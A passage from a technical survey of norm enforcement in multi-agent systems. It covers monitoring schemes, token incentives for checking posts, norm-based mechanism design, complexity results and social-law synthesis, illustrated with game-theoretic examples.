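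Alechina and colleagues propose replacing the norm with the closest one that the monitor can check, in this example a ban on driving faster than 70 mph. Their algorithm finds the replacement that leaves the fewest violations of the original norm undetected. An authority with a long motorway might choose between a few accurate cameras, which in effect limit the ban on speeding to certain places, and many cheap ones, which cover more road but require a different speed limit. Agents that plan ahead benefit from knowing which norm is actually enforced. The drawback is that the authority openly tolerates 70 mph, although drivers who understood the camera would have driven at that speed anyway.

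### Who monitors, and why

Somebody also has to act on what the monitor reports. Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer to the game tree, who decides after each of the agent's moves whether to punish or reward the agent. The table shows the payoffs after the designer has arranged for the enforcer to gain by doing its job, with the agent's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer does its job | Enforcer does the opposite |
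|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent violates** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer does its job whatever the agent does, so the agent complies, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. But if a supervisor provides the enforcer's payoffs, the supervisor needs a reason to do so, and the problem repeats one level up. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this regress ends only at a level where the norms are regimented or the sanctions are automatic. They also cite Boella and van der Torre's argument that enforcers can control one another, provided they do not collude.

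People sometimes enforce norms without being paid. *Monitoring norms*, by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, reports Berger and Hevenstone's field study of littering, which found that people in three cultural settings enforced the norm even when doing so was somewhat to their own disadvantage. A designer cannot count on this from software agents, whose own goals may conflict with monitoring.

A system can run its own monitor or pay some agents to act as inspectors, but it then bears the cost. Some researchers have proposed covering this cost from fines, but fines bring in less money when they deter violations, and none if violators can leave and return under new names. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme that needs neither a monitoring budget nor fines.

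### Tokens for checking posts

Their agents post content on a website that forbids, for example, abusive comments and copyrighted images. In each round, the system picks one agent at random to submit a post. The agent gains a utility of 1 if the post is published. Another agent can check the post first, losing between 0 and 1 in utility, and if the post is bad, the system discards it.

The scheme assumes that every post carries a reliable signature, that whoever checks a bad post recognises it, and that the checker can supply proof which others can verify in almost no time. Without such proof, agents could earn rewards by making false reports. The same danger arises when language-model agents monitor each other.

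Submitting a post costs one token. A checker earns tokens only by finding a bad post, since otherwise it could claim to have checked posts when it hadn't. If a share *b* of posts is bad, the reward is 1/*b* tokens. When *b* is 0.2, one check in five finds a bad post and earns five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Tokens are useful only for posting, but an agent without any must miss its turn.

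The number of tokens in circulation has to stay constant. If agents have too many, nobody needs to earn more by checking, and if they have too few, many cannot post. So the posting fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and the reward comes from another randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens. In the journal version, *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) defend having a random agent pay the reward instead of the violator. When violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, each agent pays the same on average under either rule. An agent also needs only one token to post, whereas if violators paid, it would need that token plus the five it might owe.

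Agents follow a threshold strategy, volunteering to check whenever they have fewer than *k* tokens. One equilibrium has a threshold of zero, so nobody checks. But Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is also an approximate Nash equilibrium in which agents do check. In this equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy alone. The operator can announce the equilibrium and ask agents to play it. If violations are accidental, volunteers then check every post and no bad post appears.

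Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents violate the norm on purpose. If every bad post were caught, no agent would submit one, so checkers would find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking. Agents would then submit bad posts again, because nobody would catch them.

Alechina and colleagues therefore aim for a low rate of violations. Suppose a bad post is worth 2 to its author if it appears, and a good one is worth 1. After an agent submits a post, the system decides at random whether to have it checked. If the system has half of all posts checked, a bad post is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, the same as a good one. In general, if a bad post is worth κ, the system must have a share 1 − 1/κ of posts checked. This is the deterrence condition again, because the agent stands to gain κ − 1 by submitting a bad post and loses κ if it is caught.

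At that rate of checking, agents have no reason to prefer either good or bad posts, so the system needs a way to steer them. The designer picks a tolerable share of bad posts, say 5%, and sets the reward at 1/0.05 = 20 tokens. The system then adjusts the checking rate according to the share of bad posts it observes.

| Observed share of bad submissions | Share of posts checked | Average value of a bad post |
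|---|---|---|
| 4% | 37.5% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.50 |

When more than 5% of submissions are bad, bad posts are worth less than good ones and agents submit fewer of them, but below 5% they are worth more. The system therefore encourages some violations, because without them agents would have no reason to check submissions. Half of the bad submissions go unchecked, so about 2.5% of all submissions appear on the site and violate the norm. In theory, the designer can make the violation rate as low as they like, given enough sufficiently patient agents. But a target of 1% requires a reward of 100 tokens, and some agent must have that many tokens to pay it.

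Checking increases the total welfare of the site and its users only if each published violation does more than 1.5 units of harm, given accidental violations, a *b* of 0.2 and a checking cost of 0.1. Welfare also rises with the average number of tokens per agent until that average reaches a critical threshold, at which nobody volunteers and monitoring collapses.

Alechina and colleagues simulated the scheme with two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and a *b* of 0.2. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one for a million rounds. When the tokens were very unequally distributed at the start, the distribution came close to the predicted one within about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as large, which they thought might still be tolerable. Taking one token from each of five agents, instead of five from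 one, spared agents sudden losses but left more of them without tokens. The simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold strategy, so these results support the claim that tokens keep circulating, but only the proof supports the claim that self-interested agents would choose the strategy.

The scheme suits open systems because newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that spends its tokens, leaves and returns under a new name gains nothing. Random selection also protects against two agents colluding to submit bad posts and collect rewards for finding each other's, since neither can arrange to be the checker and both may have to pay someone else's reward. But this protection works only against agents that pursue their own gain. If the agents keep the token accounts themselves, and the system stops whenever their records disagree, a single malicious agent can halt it by lying.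 As a remedy, Alechina and colleagues suggest known methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers.

The scheme also works poorly when many agents comply on principle. If 97% of agents never submit a bad post, the share of bad submissions cannot rise above 3%. The system then checks only about 17% of posts. At that rate a bad post is worth 1.67, so the remaining agents violate the norm every time. Each check earns volunteers 0.6 tokens on average, rather than the one token assumed in the design.

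The scheme also works only for norms that forbid a single action or the state it produces. Alechina and colleagues leave norms with triggers and deadlines, such as the ten-minute parking rule, to future work.

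## Bulling and Dastani's norm-based mechanism design

In most multi-agent systems, what an agent gains from violating a norm depends on what the others do, and a sanction may change what all of them can do next. So the designer has to know how the agents will play the whole game once the norms are in force, which is harder than calculating a fine that outweighs what one agent gains from one violation. In their longer 2011 paper, Bulling and Dastani show how to derive this game from a description of the environment and a set of norms, and how to check whether its equilibria produce the behaviour the designer wants.

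### From action specifications to a game

The designer first lists the facts that can be true or false. Each state is the set of facts that are true in it. The paper's example has three facts, *start*, *m1* and *m2*. Bulling and Dastani give *m1* and *m2* no meaning, but it may help to think of them as two lamps. Two agents each show heads or tails, and their choices turn lamps on. Both agents then wait while the system switches the lamps off and returns to the start.

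An action specification consists of a precondition, a joint action (one action for each agent) and an effect. The effect changes only the facts it mentions.

| Precondition | Agent 1, agent 2 | Effect | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | heads, heads | not start | nothing |
| start | heads, tails | lamp 1, lamp 2, not start | lamp 1, lamp 2 |
| start | tails, heads | lamp 1, lamp 2, not start | lamp 1, lamp 2 |
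| start | tails, tails | lamp 1, not start | lamp 1 |
| not start | wait, wait | start, not lamp 1, not lamp 2 | start |

The designer also lists the states the system may be in, here the four in the last column. A procedure then generates a concurrent game structure. It tries every joint action in every listed state, and draws a transition if the precondition holds and the resulting state is also on the list. A joint action that fails either test cannot take place in that state. The second test, whether the resulting state is listed, determines what effect norms have in this framework.

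Strategies are memoryless, and the agents have a choice only in the start state, so each has two strategies, always heads and always tails. Once both have chosen a strategy, the system alternates forever between the start state and one other state.

Each agent has a ranked list of LTL formulas with a whole number attached to each. A run is worth the number attached to the first formula on the list that it satisfies. The last formula is true of every run and is worth 0, so every run has a value. Bulling and Dastani consider two possible pairs of preferences:

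- **Pair 1.** Agent 1 gets 1 if both lamps are eventually on together. Agent 2 gets 1 if lamp 2 is eventually on.
- **Pair 2.** Agent 1 gets 1 if lamp 1 is never on. Agent 2 gets 1 if some lamp is eventually on but the two are never on together.

These lists turn the graph into an ordinary payoff table. If the agents' strategies together require an impossible joint action, every agent gets −1, which is lower than the payoff from any run.

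### Adding the norms

The runs a designer would accept may depend on the agents' preferences, so a normative behaviour function assigns to each preference profile an LTL formula describing those runs. It has the same role as the social choice function in ordinary mechanism design. In the lamp example, it assigns both pairs the same formula, "the two lamps are never on together".

A norm set consists of counts-as rules and sanction rules, as in 2OPL. The 2OPL interpreter applies these rules as the system runs, whereas Bulling and Dastani apply them in advance to the designer's whole list of states, replacing each state with the one that results after its sanctions are applied. They then generate a new game structure from the new list, with the same action specifications, and call this the normative update.

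The norm set *implements* the normative behaviour function if, for every preference profile under consideration, every Nash equilibrium of the updated game produces a run that satisfies the formula for that profile. The definition allows any rule for picking out the rational strategies in place of Nash equilibrium, such as the rule that each agent plays a dominant strategy.

### Heads and tails

Without norms, the designer in the lamp example does not get the desired behaviour. With the preferences in pair 1, both agents want lamp 2 on, which happens only if they show different sides. Each mismatch is an equilibrium that turns on both lamps. With pair 2, it is also an equilibrium for agent 1 to show heads and agent 2 to show tails, because neither gains by switching alone.

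Bulling and Dastani add one counts-as rule and one sanction rule:

both lamps on, not start ⇒ violation

violation ⇒ lamp 1 off

In the table, each cell gives agent 1's payoff first, and bold marks the Nash equilibria.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Pair 1, no norm | Pair 1, with norm | Pair 2, no norm | Pair 2, with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | **1, 0** | **1, 0** |
| heads, tails | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | **0, 0** | −1, −1 |
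| tails, heads | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| tails, tails | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | **0, 1** | **0, 1** |

(For pair 2 with the norm, the paper prints different payoffs, which seem to be a misprint because they do not follow from its definitions. The equilibria are the same.)

With the norm in place, both agents show the same side in every equilibrium. The two lamps are never on together, so the norm set implements the function.

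The rule "violation ⇒ lamp 1 off" regiments the norm, although it reads like a sanction. The update replaces the state in which both lamps are on with one in which only lamp 2 is on. The joint action "heads, tails" would still turn on both lamps, but no state on the new list has both on, so the action can't take place and the new state is never reached. The −1 marks this combination as impossible and is not a penalty that anyone imposes.

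This regimentation is odd because the designer has taken no action away from either agent. Each can still show heads or tails, provided that the other does the same. The agents choose simultaneously, so they could easily fail to match, and Bulling and Dastani assume that a mismatched joint action would fail. This difficulty does not appear in the equilibrium analysis, which considers only combinations in which each agent already plays its best reply to the other.

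The norm also makes agents with the first pair of preferences worse off. Each gets 1 without it and 0 with it, because the designer's formula covers only the lamps. An implemented norm need not be good for the agents who follow it, unless the designer writes their interests into the formula.

### A driver and a fine

A single driver in the car park is enough to show a sanction that works as a sanction. Suppose the facts are *parked*, *paid* and *fined*, and that a car outside the car park can park without paying, pay and park, or stay out. Whatever it chooses, it then stays where it is. The driver has this list:

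1. Eventually parked without having paid, and never fined: 3
2. Eventually parked and paid, and never fined: 2
3. Eventually parked: 1
4. Anything else: 0

The designer wants every driver who parks to pay, and uses the rules "parked, not paid ⇒ violation" and "violation ⇒ fined". With only one agent, a Nash equilibrium is that agent's best choice.

| Choice | No norm | With the fine | With the fine, but no mention of fines in the driver's list |
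|---|---|---|---|
| Park without paying | **3** | 1 | **3** |
| Pay and park | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the norm, the driver parks without paying. The fine leaves this possible but lowers the value of that run from 3 to 1, so the driver chooses to pay for parking.

The last column is for a driver who ranks parking free above paying and whose list does not include *fined*. The system still adds *fined* to the state, but this doesn't affect the value of the run, which stays at 3. In this framework, a sanction affects behaviour only by changing a fact that appears in somebody's preferences or by changing what the agents can do. The fine also has no amount, so if the designer wants a fine of 50 euros to deter less than a fine of 100, the environment needs two separate facts, and each driver's list has to rank them.

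The table is based on the assumption that the car first parks and the system then adds the fine. Under the 2011 definition, however, the update changes the listed state "parked" to "parked, fined". Parking without paying still leads to "parked" alone, which is no longer on the list. Like the lamp rule, the fine therefore makes the action impossible.

This is probably an accident of the definition. In their two-page abstract from the same year, Bulling and Dastani describe interpreters that first determine the outcome of the agents' actions and then impose norms and sanctions, which is the order the driver example requires. But the accident can change whether a norm set passes. If the fine comes after the action, the driver whose list never mentions fines will park without paying, so the norm set fails. Under the definition as written, the same driver cannot park without paying, so the norm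 set passes, and a designer who followed the definition to the letter could approve a fine that deters nobody.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a later version of the update that separates the two methods. Sanctioning norms only add facts to the states where a violation has occurred, and only regimenting norms remove runs. The driver's fine therefore counts as a sanction in that version whether or not it deters anyone.

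### How hard the two questions are

A designer can ask whether a particular norm set implements a function, or whether one exists that does. Bulling and Dastani show how hard both questions are by placing them in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question before a condition that a computer can check quickly.

For a given norm set, the question has this form:

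*For every* combination of strategies, *there is* an agent with a better strategy, or else the run satisfies the designer's formula.

If some agent has a better strategy, the combination is not an equilibrium and its run does not matter. The question begins with "for every" and alternates once, so it belongs to the second level of the hierarchy. If the designer has no norm set yet, another "there is" comes in front:

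*There is* a norm set such that, *for every* combination of strategies, either *there is* an agent with a better strategy or the resulting run satisfies the designer's formula.

That puts the question on the third level. The final test is quick in both cases because the strategies have no memory. A system with ten states must revisit a state within ten steps and then repeats itself, so a program can evaluate an LTL formula on the run without following it forever. Computing the update is also quick.

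Bulling and Dastani also prove that neither question is easier than this. Each is complete for its level, meaning that every other problem on that level can be translated into it. For the first question, the proof uses a game about a logical formula. One player sets some of the formula's variables, a second player sets the rest, and the first player wins if the formula is true whatever the second does. Bulling and Dastani construct an environment and preferences for which the first player can win exactly when some equilibrium violates the designer's wishes. For the second question, the proof adds another group of variables, and the choice of norm set fixes their values before either player moves.

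A polynomial-time algorithm for either question would prove that P equals NP. Trying every possibility is feasible only for small systems. With two agents, two actions and ten states, each agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, which makes about a million combinations. With twenty states there are about a trillion. Searching for a norm set takes even more computation. If four facts describe the ten states, a norm set can turn each state into any of sixteen, which gives 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, possible updates, and each would need its own check.

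The results also take a list of the states as given. Bulling and Dastani allow a compact notation for joint actions, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. But they measure the size of the problem by the number of states, which exceeds a million for the car park with ten cars. A designer who starts from a short program may therefore have a very large problem to check.

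These levels are still low for questions about equilibria over infinite runs. According to *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), which studies the use of subsidies to produce good equilibria, checking whether an LTL formula holds on some equilibrium path is 2EXPTIME-complete when the players have LTL goals, so the time needed can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. Much of the difference comes from memory, because agents that can remember the past have far more strategies than agents that cannot.

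### The 2016 article

The 2011 paper was inspired by 2OPL but analysed an abstract model, so a designer with a working program had to translate it into that model first. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani supply an executable specification language and show that its programs generate concurrent game structures. A designer can then write an environment as a program, run it, and use the game-theoretic analysis to predict how agents will behave in it with and without norms. The complexity results are again on the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which Bulling and Dastani call high but in line with results for related problems.

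The article may also place a different condition on the equilibria. The 2011 definition covered every equilibrium, but Alechina and colleagues, in their paper on dynamic norms, describe the article's method as finding a norm that enforces the objective "for some Nash equilibrium". That would be weak implementation, which risks bad equilibria alongside the good one. A weakness of the 2011 condition is that it is easy to meet when there are no equilibria.

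### Games without an equilibrium

Suppose agent 1 wants the two lamps never to be on together, and agent 2 wants them on together at some point. If the agents show the same side, agent 2 gains by switching, and if they show different sides, agent 1 gains by switching. This is matching pennies, which has no Nash equilibrium unless the players can randomise, and Bulling and Dastani's strategies do not allow that.

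Because no equilibrium exists, every equilibrium vacuously has whatever property the designer requires. Under the 2011 definition, the empty norm set therefore implements any requirement, even "always start", which no run of the system satisfies. A program built on this definition would report that no norms are necessary, although the theory makes no prediction about what the agents will do.

Stricter notions of rationality make the problem worse because they rule out more combinations of strategies. Bulling and Dastani planned to extend their analysis to one such notion, dominant strategies. In the lamp example without norms, agents with the first pair of preferences have no dominant strategy, since each wants to do the opposite of the other. For that pair, the empty norm set fails the test in Nash equilibrium, because both equilibria turn on both lamps, but it passes the test in dominant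 strategies, even though the designer learns less about the agents' behaviour.

The rule about −1 creates a related gap when there are three or more agents. Suppose three agents each choose one of three radio channels, and a joint action can take place only if all three choose the same channel. If they choose three different channels, all get −1, and no agent can change this by switching alone. The combination therefore counts as a Nash equilibrium but produces no run, a case the definition does not cover.

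Bulling and Dastani's definition could in principle be repaired easily by requiring an equilibrium to exist, as *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* already does in its definition of strong implementation. The search for a norm set would still be no higher than the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. For each candidate, a program would have to answer two second-level questions instead of one. The new question is whether there is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating.

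Requiring only that some equilibrium be good would make the search easier. The question would then be whether there is a norm set and a combination of strategies such that no agent gains by deviating and the resulting run is acceptable. The two existential quantifiers, over norm sets and over strategies, are now adjacent and count as one, so the question drops to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But the designer would have to persuade the agents to play that equilibrium rather than another.

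### What a norm may change

A sanction rule can make any fact true or false. In the car park, the designer could replace the fine with this rule:

violation ⇒ paid

If the system applies the rule after each action, a car that parks without paying ends up in the state "parked, paid". Every run then satisfies "every parked car has paid", although the operator has received no money. A delivery firm could write a rule that makes *delivered* true whenever a van is late. The formulas have the same truth values whether a parcel has arrived or a rule has only declared that it has.

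Human designers would probably notice that such a rule is useless, but a program that searches for a norm set might well return a set containing it, because that set meets every condition in the definition. The program can turn any state into any combination of facts by writing one counts-as rule for each state.

Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that norms can steer agents in "(almost) arbitrary ways" because agents' preferences and norm sets use the same facts. Their remedy is to let norms change only facts that have been marked as changeable. In the car park, the designer might mark only *fined*, since an operator can impose a fine by decree but cannot create a payment. They describe the resulting mechanism as possibly much weaker but more natural.

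It is weaker because the marked facts must also be ones that agents care about. If *fined* is the only fact a norm may change, no norm set can influence a driver whose list omits fines, except by making actions impossible. Adding *parked* to the marked facts would let the operator tow the car away, which changes a fact on every driver's list, but the operator would then need a tow truck. Choosing which facts to mark therefore requires judging what the institution can bring about, which the formal method cannot determine.

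### What the designer has to know

The designer does not need to know the agents' actual preferences, but does need a list of all the preferences they might have. The normative behaviour function lets the designer require less of some agents than of others. Suppose some drivers are so rich that they would rather be fined (value 2) than pay at the machine (value 1). They park without paying and accept the fine, so the norm set fails if the designer wants every parked car to have paid. But for these drivers the designer could require only that every unpaid car is fined. The same norm set then implements the function for both kinds of driver.

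The list gives no such protection if it omits a kind of driver. If the designer never considers drivers who don't care about fines, the check succeeds even though such drivers may still arrive. Alechina and colleagues point out that in open systems, where different organisations develop the agents, information about preferences is often unavailable. They therefore state objectives in terms of what agents can do, using the logic ATL*. It can express, for instance, that each ambulance at a hospital can always get into its own parking place, whatever the other vehicles do. The designer can guarantee this without knowing what the other agents want, by making it illegal for anyone else to park there.

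This guarantee is stronger than a prediction about equilibria, but it is harder to obtain. The norms and strategies in Alechina and colleagues' approach have memory, and finding a norm for typical objectives takes doubly or triply exponential time in the worst case. Their basic method also relies on regimentation. If a designer can only punish violations, the prediction still depends on how agents weigh the punishment.

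Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a compromise for that case. Their logics can express that agents cannot cause a bad outcome without incurring at least a certain collection of sanctions. For the car park, a program could verify that anyone who parks without paying incurs at least one fine. The designer learns the minimum penalty for a violation, but not whether a driver will accept it. Checking such a statement is PSPACE-complete.

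Bulling and Dastani's 2011 definitions also assume that the system detects every violation and applies the sanction in each state that violates a norm. They do not model a camera that catches 40% of offenders or an inspector who fines the wrong car. The driver in the example pays because the fine is certain. Since the lists assign values to whole runs and not to probabilities, the designer cannot use them to calculate how often the inspector has to come.

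### Agents with memory, and agents that cooperate

Considering only memoryless strategies keeps the calculations manageable, but the check can then miss what agents with memory will do. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with a charging point on the left and a forbidden storeroom on the right, and returns to the junction after each trip. It values a run at 2 if it eventually visits both places, at 1 if it visits only the charging point, and at 0 otherwise. Without memory, it has to turn the same way every time. Always turning left is worth 1 and always turning right is worth 0, so the designer would conclude from the check that the robot will stay out of the storeroom and that no norm is needed. But a robot that remembers its last trip will charge first and then enter the storeroom, because that run is worth 2.

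The designer can avoid this mistake by adding a fact such as *charged* to the states, so that the junction before charging and the junction after charging are different states. Each added fact can double the number of states, and the designer has to foresee which parts of the past an agent might use.

Memory can also help a designer. In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation kept the two delivery robots to the speed limit. An agent without memory cannot make that threat unless the state records who has been speeding. A norm set may then fail in the framework even though real agents would have upheld the norm among themselves.

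Nash equilibrium considers only agents that deviate alone, so a norm set can pass the equilibrium test and still fail when agents act together. Suppose two firms face the payoffs from the first speeding example, with a high price in place of keeping the limit and a low price in place of speeding. The only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, which suits a designer who wants low prices for customers. But if the firms can make a binding agreement, they will both charge the high price and earn 3 each instead of 1.

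Bulling and Dastani leave robustness against group deviation for future work and suggest two approaches. In the first, each agent has its own set of facts for expressing its preferences. The designer represents agents that are insensitive to sanctions by keeping the facts they care about separate from the facts that norms can change. In the second, only some of the agents play rationally and the rest may do anything. The rational agents' strategies then don't determine a single run, so the designer has to consider a set of runs.

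Both suggestions would make the framework more realistic, but they deal with agents that ignore sanctions or behave unpredictably, whereas the two firms respond to incentives. To rule out the firms' agreement, the designer could replace Nash equilibrium with strong equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together. The definition of implementation allows this substitution. However, the pricing game has no strong equilibrium, because the firms would jointly abandon the low price and either firm would abandon the high price on its own. The norm set would therefore pass again under the 2011 definition, so the designer would also have to require that an equilibrium exists.

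## Social laws that self-interested agents will obey

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, robots avoid collisions only if all of them keep to the right. A social law in this model is a list of actions, each with a condition under which agents must not take it. A useful law also leaves agents able to reach their goals. Alechina and colleagues report in their paper on dynamic norms that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed law, but nobody knows a quick way to find a useful one in every case.

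Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) write in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* that universal obedience has long been a basic assumption of research on social laws. They call it a paradox that a self-interested agent should obey a law that it knows will lower its payoff. A designer can look for laws that agents have no reason to break, or pay agents to accept the restrictions.

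### The choice to comply

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) lets each agent decide whether to obey a law. It models the system as a graph of states in which each arrow is a transition caused by one agent's action. A law is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one way out of every state. Each agent has a list of goals numbered in order of increasing priority, and its utility is the number of the highest goal that the system guarantees. The goals are formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), which distinguishes what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one.

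In their example, two agents share one resource. Suppose that two robots share a charger. Whichever robot has it can keep it for another step or hand it over, and either may have it at the start. Each robot wants the charger as much as possible, and the upper part of its list looks like this:

| Level | Goal |
|---|---|
| 8 | It has the charger at every moment |
| 7 | It always gets the charger back, and could then keep it for good |
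| 6 | It always gets the charger back |
| 5 | In some possible future, it secures the charger for good |
| 4 | At every moment, there is some possible future in which it gets the charger back |

Without a law, both robots are at level 4, because either might hand the charger over but neither has to. A law could forbid keeping the charger for a second step. If both robots obey, they take turns and both rise to level 6. If only one obeys, it stays at level 4, while the other rises to level 7 because it always gets the charger back and may then keep it. The table shows how many levels each robot gains, with robot 1 first.

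| | Robot 2 complies | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Robot 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both robots would be better off under the law than without it, but each gains by breaking it if the other obeys. Full compliance is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. The other three outcomes are all equilibria, so the theory predicts that at least one robot will ignore the law.

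Ågotnes and colleagues call a law a Nash implementation if it forbids something and full compliance with it is a Nash equilibrium. Even a law that harms every agent can meet this condition. The charger example allows eight different laws, and according to the utilities they list, all except the law that makes the robots take turns are Nash implementations. One of these seven forbids ever handing the charger over. Under that law, a robot that starts without the charger never gets it, so both robots fall from level 4 to level 0. Yet neither gains by disobeying alone, because all it could do is give the charger away. A designer should therefore also require that the law leave every agent better off. No law in this example meets both conditions, because only the turn-taking law benefits both robots, and they would break it.

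A norm set with sanctions could make defection less attractive. Retaliation could too, but it is impossible in this game because each robot decides before the system starts whether to follow the whole law or ignore it.

A new law is less of a risk to some agents than to others, depending on their goals. A law that everybody obeys removes possible futures, so it cannot harm a robot whose only goal is never to collide, and it cannot help a robot whose only goal is to keep some route to the roof open.

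A program can check in polynomial time whether a law is a Nash implementation by comparing each agent's utility when all agents comply with its utility when it alone defects. Deciding whether such a law exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. Ågotnes and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a system in which a law sets each variable to "true" or "false". The agents reach their highest goals only if both comply and these values make the formula true. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class as Shoham and Tennenholtz's, although agents may now disobey.

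In this model, each agent's utilities only rank outcomes for that agent. A gain of three levels for one robot can't be compared with a gain of two for the other, or with a sum of money, so a designer can't use these utilities to calculate a fine or a compensation payment.

### Creating and removing equilibria

In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) returns to laws that agents cannot break, but uses them to influence how agents choose among the actions still allowed. His norms are finite-state machines that switch agents' actions on and off as the system runs. They can create an equilibrium in a game that has none, or remove equilibria that the designer dislikes.

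The lamp game has no equilibrium when agent 1 wants the lamps never to be on together and agent 2 wants them on together at some point. If a norm forbids agent 2 to show heads, agent 2 always shows tails, agent 1 also always shows tails, and the lamps are never on together. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Forbidding agent 1 to show heads instead would also create an equilibrium, but with both lamps on.

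Perelli proves that a designer who may switch off any action at any time can always create an equilibrium. The designer picks a possible run and, at every step, switches off every action that is not part of it. This result is limited, since agents left with only one strategy each are automatically in equilibrium. The problem is harder when the designer can switch off only certain actions.

Perelli's example of removing equilibria is a network in which two agents exchange files. At each step, an agent can upload a piece of its own file, which the other downloads one step later. Each agent wants to keep downloading forever. The designer does not want them to ever download at the same time, because that would overload the system.

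| Behaviour | Nash equilibrium? | Do the agents get what they want? | Does the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both upload at every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| They take turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither ever uploads | Yes | No | Yes |

Perelli's norm blocks agent 1's uploads at odd steps and agent 2's at even steps. This makes simultaneous downloads impossible, so every remaining equilibrium meets the designer's objective. However, the equilibrium in which nobody uploads survives, because an agent gains nothing by uploading. To remove it, the designer would have to add the continued transfer of both files to the objective, and the norm would then have to force some uploads by disabling the option not to upload.

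Blocking actions can also use the designer's money or energy. Perelli considers single costs, such as the price of installing a lock, and repeated costs, such as the electricity a barrier uses each time it closes. With single costs, a program can try the sets of blockable actions from cheapest to most expensive until it finds one that works. For repeated costs, the model has a generator that adds a fixed amount of energy per step to a battery of limited capacity, and the norm must never drain the battery to zero. If blocking one upload for one step takes 3 units and the generator supplies 2, a norm that blocks one upload at every step will eventually drain a battery of any size.

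To find norms, Perelli adds a player to the game who switches the other players' actions on and off. A norm is then a strategy for this player, so existing methods for finding strategies apply. Deciding whether some norm produces at least one good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete. For a norm under which every equilibrium is good, Perelli gives an algorithm that may take triply exponential time. Neither kind of cost changes these results. As in Bulling and Dastani's 2011 definition, a game with no equilibrium counts as one in which every equilibrium is good.

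### Guarantees that need no knowledge of goals

Perelli's designer must know what each agent wants. In their paper on dynamic norms, Alechina, Perelli and colleagues use a similar extra player that does not have this knowledge. Their program takes the actions available to each agent, the effects of those actions, the norms already in force and an objective written in the logic ATL*. It returns a new norm that guarantees the objective, or reports that none exists.

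In their example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask for work. A request makes the next state "work", and if both agents wait, the next state is "rest". The objective is that two consecutive rests follow every period of work. A suitable norm forbids agent 2 to ask during the two moves after each request. The norm in the paper starts this ban one step too late, apparently by mistake. The norm needs a memory because the state "rest" is the same after one rest as after two. Without a memory, the designer would have to forbid asking in both "work" and "rest", so agent 2 could never ask again after its first request.

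The search takes doubly or triply exponential time, depending on the kind of objective. A strategic permission requires that a group be able to achieve something whatever the others do, such as the ambulances' access to their parking places. A strategic prohibition requires that a group not have such an ability, such as a gang of young drivers' ability to hold a road race.

| Objective | Question for the program | Time in the worst case |
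|---|---|---|
| Permission | *Is there* a norm, and a strategy for the group, that works *for every* response by the others? | Doubly exponential |
| Prohibition | *Is there* a norm such that, *for every* strategy of the group, *there is* a response that defeats it? | Triply exponential |

If a prohibition covers all the agents, none are left to respond, and the running time drops back to doubly exponential. Norms can also apply to only some agents. For example, forbidding everyone to drive fast would stop the road race but also delay ambulances, whereas forbidding only the gang would stop the race without delaying them.

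New objectives may also require repealing old norms. Alechina and colleagues handle this by testing every subset of the existing norms, which takes up to 1,024 tests for ten norms.

Sometimes agents need new actions as well. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) describes two household robots that fetch an old man's medicine. If the drawer sticks, one robot cannot open it alone, so the other needs permission to help. The paper's logic covers granting and revoking actions. Deciding whether a change of limited size achieves a goal is only NP-complete. The agents' strategies have no memory, and the objectives are written in ATL, a simpler relative of ATL*.

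### The fewest bans

A program that searches for a norm can return one that is stricter than necessary. For example, a norm that never lets agent 2 ask for work also satisfies the objective about rest, because no period of work ever occurs. The designer could add the objective that agent 2 can always ask again eventually, but would have to think of every such freedom in advance.

In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) look instead for the law with the fewest bans. In their example, three factories each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day.

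| Law | Bans | Can the fish die if everyone obeys? | If the fish die, is some factory always responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory has its own day | 6 | No | Yes |
| A avoids day 1, B day 2 and C day 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| A avoids day 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| No law | 0 | Yes | No |

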